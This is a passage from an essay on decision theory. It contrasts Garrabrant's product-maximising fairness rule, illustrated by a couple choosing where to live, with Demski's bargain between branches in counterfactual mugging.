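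In both examples, the people who receive fair treatment exist in the branch that happened, and fairness to them can depend on chances they have lost. Bob is in Atlanta, but he can be told that he had a good chance of California. In counterfactual mugging, however, the person the agent would have been after heads does not exist and can't be treated unfairly. Demski's bargain between the heads and tails branches, which also maximises a product, therefore lacks the support that the couple gives to Garrabrant's rule. It needs some other reason to care about a branch that is not real.

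Even for the couple, the answer depends on a probability they no longer hold. With the figures above, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of a job offer was greater than 2/9. A couple who had put it at 10% would move to Boston, even though, once no offer came, they would have the same desires and the same two cities to choose from as a couple who had put it higher. Bob could reasonably ask why he should live in Atlanta because of an estimate that may have been too optimistic.
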